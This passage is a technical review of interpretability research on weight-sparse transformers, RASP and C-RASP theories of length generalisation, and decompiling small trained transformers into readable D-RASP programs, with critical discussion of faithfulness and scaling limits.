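Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a looser constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their models could learn any operation a Transformer can perform, but with very few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a model is less able to spread one concept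 over many dimensions.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they chose which nodes to keep with a method similar to subnetwork probing, and fixed every other node at its average activation. A node here is much smaller than a head. It is a single neuron, one dimension of a query, key or value, or one dimension of the residual stream where a component takes its input or adds its output. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

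One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. Its query is always positive, so the final position attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

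In RASP, this would be roughly

```
is_quote   = (tokens == double) or (tokens == single)
quote_type = 1 if tokens == double else -1
closing    = aggregate(select(is_quote, True, ==), quote_type)
```

The circuit is as short as a program a person might write. But it uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its neurons and attention dimensions have to the rest of the network, so it doesn't fully describe what they do in other text.

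Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head applies a threshold to the result. McCann's trained bracket model also took an average but then multiplied it by the position to get a count. This circuit lacks that step, so its result depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would fail to close nested lists properly if the lists were long enough. The model also closed a simple list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained unmatched brackets. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence for an explanation than a good fit to the original task.

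Circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on Python code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Whether the small circuits are real

Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit from the intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

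Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on English text and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. The same search also found circuits for a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

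Some of the circuits also behaved differently from the full model. In one test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori used only sentences with one man and one woman to search for circuits. In those sentences, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second person. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none because they relied on this shortcut, which the full model could not have been using.

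These results are evidence against the search method rather than against sparse training. Drori also replaced unused nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The evidence for the quotation-mark circuit is stronger, because Gao and colleagues also checked the role of its nodes by patching activations.

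### What the constraints cost

If ordinary training already led to readable programs, constraints like these should barely reduce a model's ability or increase the compute it needs. That is true for counting and sorting short lists, but not for language models. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and they have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

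Limiting the number of active neurons seems to require fewer resources. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP could be active at each token. A dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons to reach the same loss, but its neurons were harder to describe. A language model wrote descriptions of individual neurons and used them to predict when the neurons would be active. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense one, where guessing would give 50%. For 15 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction. Each of these circuits explains only a single prediction, though, and the constraint doesn't simplify the attention heads.

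Some of the lost performance is not evidence that ordinary models work differently from programs. Sparse weights are inefficient partly because current chips multiply dense matrices much more efficiently. Some algorithms also need a larger model when it can use only simple operations. Lee and colleagues' handwritten program for adding $n$-digit numbers takes $n + 2$ layers, although a shorter one may exist.

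In other cases, a compact program exists but training doesn't find it. Friedman and colleagues adapted the RASP program for reversing a sequence into a two-layer Transformer Program. Training from random weights reached only about 24% token accuracy on inputs of up to 16 tokens. When they fixed both heads' variables and matching rules and the MLP's input variables in advance, the model learned the rest and reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When they left only the second head's rule to training, accuracy was at most 40.3%.

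The clearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues' measurements within single training runs, before and after the choices became discrete. Partway through one run on addition, the model got 90.5% of whole answers right while it could still mix several options, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right. After further training, the final result was only 56.1%. On counting equally frequent tokens, five models all exceeded 99.89% while they could mix options, but four lost accuracy as the temperature fell. Gradient descent found good solutions in these runs, but they depended on mixtures that no single set of discrete choices could reproduce.

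Constrained models therefore show that gradient descent can find readable programs when the design favours them, but not that it does so without such constraints. Some evidence suggests that dense models use similar methods. Long lists misled both Gao and colleagues' sparse model and dense models of similar ability. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from a dense model's activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) test the question more directly in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, by looking for programs in models trained without such constraints.

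## Recovering programs from ordinarily trained models

Some ordinarily trained models keep working on inputs much longer than the short ones they were trained on. Researchers had reason to expect short programs in these models and not in the others, because a model should only be able to do this if it has learned a general algorithm rather than rules of thumb for short inputs.

### The length-generalisation conjecture

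In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction. They conjecture that a decoder-only Transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs is likely to generalise to longer ones under three conditions:

- A single Transformer, with one fixed set of weights, can do the task at every length.
- A simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, solves the task.
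- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a Transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Its variables are small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or step from one position to the next, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. The conjecture is based on the idea that Transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data.

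Whether models learn to copy sequences longer than those they were trained on depends on the tokens. If the tokens are all different, as in "a c d b", induction is enough, because the current token has only one earlier occurrence. Models trained on sequences of up to 40 different tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. If the sequence contains only two kinds of token, as in "a b a a b", the current token has several earlier occurrences, so the model has to track positions exactly. RASP-L doesn't allow the arithmetic this requires, and models did not generalise to longer sequences.

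Counting from one number to another, sorting and finding the most frequent token also have short RASP-L programs, and models generalised to longer inputs on all three. Addition and parity don't have short programs, and models did no better than chance on them when inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

The conjecture also predicted which changes to a task would help. Parity has no simple RASP-L program because it needs a running total, but the model can write that total into its own output. Zhou and colleagues labelled each bit with a letter, so that 0 0 1 1 0 became "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0". The model had to answer "+ c − d +", giving the letter of each 1 and marking whether the count of 1s so far was even (+) or odd (−). Each of these steps has a short program. Once the training inputs were longer than about 35 bits, most runs were perfect on 50 bits. But when the task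 was to find the most frequent token, writing out extra steps required a more complicated program than the original task and made generalisation worse.

These results concern behaviour only. Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim that the learned weights are close to those of a compiled program.

### C-RASP and the formal version

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so no one could prove that a task lacks a program in it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced it with an extended version of C-RASP, a language in which programs can only count positions, add and subtract the counts, compare them, and combine the results with "and" and "not". This C-RASP program checks whether "ab" occurs anywhere in a string:

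```
after_a(i)  = (number of positions j with j = i-1 and token a) >= 1
ends_ab(i)  = (token at i is b) and after_a(i)
count_ab(i) = number of positions j <= i where ends_ab(j) is true
answer(i)   = count_ab(i) >= 1
```

Conditions on position must be local, like "the position just before", or periodic, like "every third position". Induction fits these limits because it needs only the previous position and a match between tokens.

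Copying arbitrary strings does not. The proof resembles Sanford and colleagues' argument about one-layer models, with Alice holding the first half of the input and Bob the second. Because attention can depend on position only in local or periodic ways, Alice can summarise her half for Bob in about $C\log N$ bits, where $N$ is its length and $C$ depends on the model but not on $N$. An arbitrary binary string of length $N$ contains $N$ bits, so the summary is too short for long enough strings. Unlike Sanford and colleagues' theorem, this result holds for any fixed number of layers.

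Huang, Yang and colleagues also proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task with such a C-RASP program. For each context length $n$, the learner picks a Transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and has nearly the lowest possible complexity. This complexity measure includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention that depends on position alone. If one program solves the task at every length, the measure stays bounded as $n$ grows, so the learner has only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are that long. For all large enough $n$, the chosen Transformer is therefore correct up to length $n$.

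Real training uses gradient descent on a sample of inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But Huang, Yang and colleagues found that its predictions held in experiments on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens generalised to 150 tokens on the 13 languages and failed to on the other four.

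*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what decoder-only Transformers can do. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the framework the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of, but also describes a serious gap. Under the theorem, generalisation starts once the training inputs are long enough, but the theorem doesn't give that length. Lin, Bergsträßer and colleagues studied whether it can be calculated in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. Earlier work had shown how to calculate it for one-layer C-RASP programs and some two-layer ones, but no method works for all programs.

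A C-RASP program can encode equations. For example, it could accept only strings whose token counts encode a solution of $x^4+y^4+z^4=w^4$ in positive whole numbers. The smallest solution has $w = 422{,}481$, so the program would reject every string shorter than 422,481 tokens. Training on shorter strings can't distinguish it from a program that rejects everything.

### Decompilers that work on compiled models

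Even a perfect predictor of generalisation would not show what is inside a model. The obvious way to find out is to reverse what Tracr does and recover a program from the model's weights. The earliest attempts did this with models that Tracr had compiled.

Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, generated random RASP programs, compiled them and trained a neural network to predict the program from the weights. It predicted up to 73% of program tokens correctly. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a similar network on about 533,000 compiled programs. Their network takes in each weight matrix as one token and outputs RASP code. On 1,000 new programs of 5 to 12 lines, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same as the original. For example, it might write the absolute value of a count where the original program replaced negative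 values with zero, which gives the same result because counts are never negative. Langosco, Baker and colleagues also worked on decompiling Tracr models in 2024.

These success rates are weak evidence that the method would work on ordinarily trained models. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are very sparse, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. Their network is also about a thousand times the size of the models it decompiles. A more basic problem is that every model in the training data contains a program by construction, so the network has not learned to tell whether a model contains one and would produce code for any weights.

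Baker tried to produce models more like ordinarily trained ones by compressing compiled models, as Lindner and colleagues had done, and by training new models from scratch. But Baker trained the new models to imitate the output of every block of a compiled model, so they still learned the program's intermediate steps.

### Rewriting a Transformer in D-RASP

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues use a different approach that needs no examples of compiled models. They rewrite the whole Transformer as a very large program, then delete everything that doesn't affect its predictions. Their target language, Decompiled RASP (D-RASP), has the same basic operations as RASP but keeps the Transformer's real numbers and softmax.

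A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the token and the position as one-hot vectors. `select` compares a query variable $q$ with a key variable $k$ using a matrix $A$, and gives position $i$ a score for each position $s$ up to and including its own:

$$\alpha(i,s) = q_i\,A\,k_s^\top.$$

`aggregate` adds up one or more of these tables of scores, applies the softmax, and uses the result as weights to average another variable. An elementwise operation applies any function at each position separately, as an MLP does. `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get logits.

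Unlike RASP, D-RASP can express degrees of preference between positions, so it can describe trained heads that RASP can't. D-RASP programs that round their results, satisfy a technical condition on their matrices and don't use positions can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP programs.

The rewriting follows the path expansion. For a head in the first layer, both the query and the key can come from the token or the position, which gives four `select` lines with the matrices

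$$W_E W_{QK} W_E^\top,\quad W_E W_{QK} W_P^\top,\quad W_P W_{QK} W_E^\top,\quad W_P W_{QK} W_P^\top,$$

where $W_P$ holds the position embeddings. The rows and columns stand for tokens or positions, so the arbitrary axes of the residual stream disappear. The head then needs two `aggregate` lines, one for the tokens it collects and one for the positions. Later layers repeat this with every variable that earlier layers have produced. The MLPs, which the original path expansion left out, become elementwise operations.

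Layer normalisation is the one obstacle, because no fixed matrix can reproduce a rescaling that depends on the input. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues assume that replacing the rescaling factor with a constant does not noticeably change the model's predictions. They cite evidence that trained language models can do without layer normalisation after some fine-tuning. They proved that if the assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the Transformer.

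This program is useless to a reader because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. If a model has four heads per layer and each MLP splits into separate functions of its inputs, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, because the heads add four new variables for each existing one and the MLP then doubles the total. A model that starts with two variables has 2,000 before the fourth layer. Each head in that layer needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which makes 4 million lines per head. The full program for a four-layer model has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model.

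### Cutting the program down

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues shorten the program with a pruning method from circuit discovery. Each connection gets a trainable gate, and closing the gate replaces what the connection carries with a learned constant. Training balances closing as many gates as possible against keeping the predictions close to the original model's, as measured by the KL divergence. It also learns the constants that stand in for layer normalisation.

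They avoid writing out all 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole heads and MLPs. They then expand what is left into separate paths, prune those, and finally prune individual pairs of queries and keys. Along the way, they try to replace each MLP that has several inputs with a sum of functions of one input each. In the finished programs, 88% of the MLP operations had a single input.

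The remaining matrices and functions are still tables of learned numbers. For each one, the method tries replacements from a library of simple operations called primitives. The primitives for `select` include "same token", "previous position", "every third position" and "equal attention to everything". Those for MLPs include leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. If no primitive works well enough for a matrix, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read. If none works for an MLP, a person has to inspect examples of its inputs and their effects.

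Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the original model make the same prediction at every relevant position. Decompilation succeeds if some pruned program reaches 90% match accuracy, and the researchers then choose the shortest program that does.

### The induction circuit, found automatically

One model learned to copy a sequence of up to 50 different numbers. It had two layers with one head each and a 64-dimensional stream, and it still copied 99.2% of sequences correctly when they were 101 to 150 numbers long. Apart from special rules for the markers at the start, middle and end, the recovered program is

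```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k == q))
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

The first two lines are the previous-token head, and the next two are the induction head. Suppose the model has to copy 14, 23, 6 and has already written 14 and 23:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
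| `token` | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 | 23 |
| `a1` | start | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | separator | 14 |

The 23 at position 7 matches the 23 that `a1` stores at position 4, so `a2` holds the 6 from that position, and the model writes 6 next. At the next step, the match leads to the separator instead of another number, so the bias makes the model write the end marker.

This is nearly the same as the two-line RASP program for induction, and the method recovered it without anyone specifying what to look for. Every operation matched a primitive, and the program agreed with the model on 94% of inputs. Unlike Elhage and colleagues' models, this one had position embeddings in its residual stream, so it could also have implemented induction through Q-composition.

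A circuit found by ordinary methods would be less general than the program. The number to copy could be anywhere in the input, so a circuit drawn over positions would need a connection from every position, while the program covers them all with one line of code.

### What the other programs look like

Some tasks need only an average. To find the most frequent letter in a string, the program averages `token` over all positions and picks the letter with the largest share. Pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line one to essentially the same three lines, so the four-layer model had far more components than it used.

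Sorting needed one head and one MLP. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, the model writes 4, 9, 10, 15. At each step, the head puts more weight on numbers slightly larger than the current one, so from 9 it attends more to 10 than to 15. The MLP keeps only the largest entry of the head's output. After 15, there is no larger number, so attention spreads out, and the MLP turns this into the end marker. The RASP sorting program, which counts smaller numbers, has no such graded weighting.

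Another program solves a problem that tripped up Gao and colleagues' sparse model, whose estimate of how deeply a list was nested got weaker as the text got longer. The task here is a language of brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. The program averages over the whole input, which gives the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker. There is always exactly one start marker, so its share provides a unit of measurement. Another "a" is allowed only if

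$$\text{share of a} - \text{share of b} < 4 \times \text{share of the start marker}.$$

After "a a a a", the shares are 4/5, 0 and 1/5. The two sides are equal, so the rule doesn't allow the model to open a fifth bracket. Dividing by the length scales both sides by the same factor, so the rule works at any length. Tracr's counting heads use their start token in a similar way.

Some models used less natural versions of this rule. The model for brackets nested at most two deep gave "a" and "b" unequal weights in its average, then corrected for this in later steps. It was perfectly accurate up to length 150, but a programmer would have no reason to write the rule that way.

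The program can also change after the model has learned the task. In one version of copying, single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not, so the model had to match two tokens at once. At training step 3,300, the model did this by adding two sets of attention scores, one for each token. The fully trained model instead used an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable, with a dimension for every possible combination. Both were almost perfectly accurate, and the earlier program was simpler.

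### Which models could be decompiled

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 11 algorithmic tasks and the 17 regular languages from the earlier study. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. They counted a model as generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| | Tasks where the best model generalised | Decompiled | Tasks where it did not | Decompiled |
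|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Regular languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised were copying with repeated tokens, parity and addition, as the conjecture predicts. For some tasks, the experiments also included other architectures and earlier checkpoints. Across all of these algorithmic models, decompilation succeeded on exactly those that generalised.

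This is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a short program, but weaker evidence that it usually does. For each task, they trained models with all 108 combinations of several settings and kept the one that generalised best. They did this deliberately, because those are the models in which theory predicts a program, but the table therefore doesn't show what share of ordinary training runs end in one.

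A follow-up study comes closer. It trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, using the same settings but a new seed for every model.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
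| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Decompilability is still clearly linked to generalisation, but at least three models generalised without being decompilable, and at least three were decompilable without meeting the 90% standard for generalisation. Results on the harder tasks also depended heavily on the random seed, and only one model in ten learned to count in a way that generalised.

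When decompilation worked, different seeds often led to similar programs. All ten models trained on the most-frequent-letter task decompiled to the same program, even though pruning had left seven different graphs of heads and MLPs. The program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each operation, so it removes some of the variation that makes trained models hard to compare. On the copying tasks, different seeds still led to three or four distinct programs.

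Three of the nine successes on regular languages are close to trivial. For strings containing only 1s, the recovered program is a constant. For two other languages, it is a table of which tokens may follow the current one, with no attention.

### What a failure means

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues argue that when the method fails to decompile a model that doesn't generalise, the failure reflects how the model works, not a flaw in the method. They argue that such a model relies on rules of thumb for which no short program exists.

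The bracket languages show why a failure alone doesn't support this conclusion. The method worked for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3. The depth-3 model was 100% accurate at every length tested, and the depth-4 program would solve the depth-3 task if its 4 were changed to a 3. The task therefore doesn't rule out a short program, though the model may have learned a different solution. All five failures among the generalising language models happened at the same step, when replacing layer normalisation with a constant changed the predictions too much.

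The researchers accept that their method can miss a short program for this reason, but they say this is uncommon because the assumption about layer normalisation usually holds for models that generalise. That is true of the algorithmic tasks, but 5 of the 14 languages are exceptions, which is too many to call uncommon.

The language for one of the five requires the model to remember the latest instruction among many irrelevant tokens. Huang, Yang and colleagues had proved that no C-RASP program exists for this language and three others. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that this limit explains why Transformers keep making occasional errors on such tasks. The new model nevertheless scored 100% up to length 150. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their test strings were too easy to expose its errors. If so, the failure to decompile the model revealed more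 about its algorithm than its test score did.

The test is harder to pass for models that don't generalise, because the program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including long ones where the model's answers are wrong and erratic. A short program might describe the model's behaviour on short inputs perfectly and still fail. To check this, the researchers took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. Three passed the layer-normalisation step, but the other three still had almost no matching predictions. Some models that don't generalise may therefore contain a short program for short inputs, while others seem not to.

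A few of the models had not learned their task. The addition model was only 50% accurate at training lengths, and the model for one of the languages was 68.1% accurate. Their failures provide little evidence about how a model carries out a task it has learned.

### How much of a recovered program is readable

Even a three-line program can contain many unexplained numbers. Across the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. The rest are learned matrices and functions that a person has to interpret from plots. In the sorting program, one `select` line contains a matrix of more than 22,000 entries, with a row and a column for each of about 150 numbers. The entries follow a simple pattern, but the line count doesn't measure the work needed to see it.

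Primitives can also make the match worse. The average stayed at 95%, but the match fell from 94% to 86% for one counting program and from 92% to 80% for one program on interleaved strings. Both are below the 90% standard, which the researchers had applied before this step.

They reply that the unreplaced matrices are still much easier to interpret than ordinary weights, because their rows and columns stand for tokens and positions. They also point out that anyone who works out what an MLP does can add that operation to the library as a new primitive. But the library reflects what its designers expected to find, so an operation no one thought of will always remain a table.

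The match criterion is also limited because it compares only outputs. A model that generalises is right on most inputs, so any correct program would agree with it most of the time, even one the model doesn't use. The way the program is derived is better evidence that the model uses it. Most of the program's matrices are products of the model's own weights, and the method mainly deletes terms from an exact description of the model.

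But it also trains constants to replace the deleted parts and new MLPs to replace the original ones. Christensen and Riggs had warned that this kind of training can build a new circuit instead of revealing the old one. Interchange interventions on the program's variables and the matching activations in the unpruned model would test more directly whether that has happened.

Pruning runs with different penalties gave fairly consistent results. For 17 of 21 models, every successful run found a graph that contained the published one or was contained in it, and for 10 models every run gave the same program.

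### The distance to language models

These models have one to four layers, and each was trained on a single artificial task. They also use learned absolute position embeddings, which most current language models no longer use. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues chose these embeddings because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for them, and note that many of the recovered programs don't use positions anyway.

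Size is a harder problem. The counting rule that gives 16,201,616 lines for four layers of four heads would give about $6 \times 10^{32}$ lines for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The method avoids writing out the full program, but it still relies on pruning nearly everything early, which works when a model does one simple thing.

The researchers think a short program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. They find it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, and cite induction heads as evidence, since the copying program describes the same mechanism. But recovering programs from language models is much harder. In Redwood Research's tests on web text, the simple two-step circuit recovered only 35% of the loss, and the fuller description had to include longer matches and repeated words, which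 don't come up when the whole task is to copy a list of different numbers.
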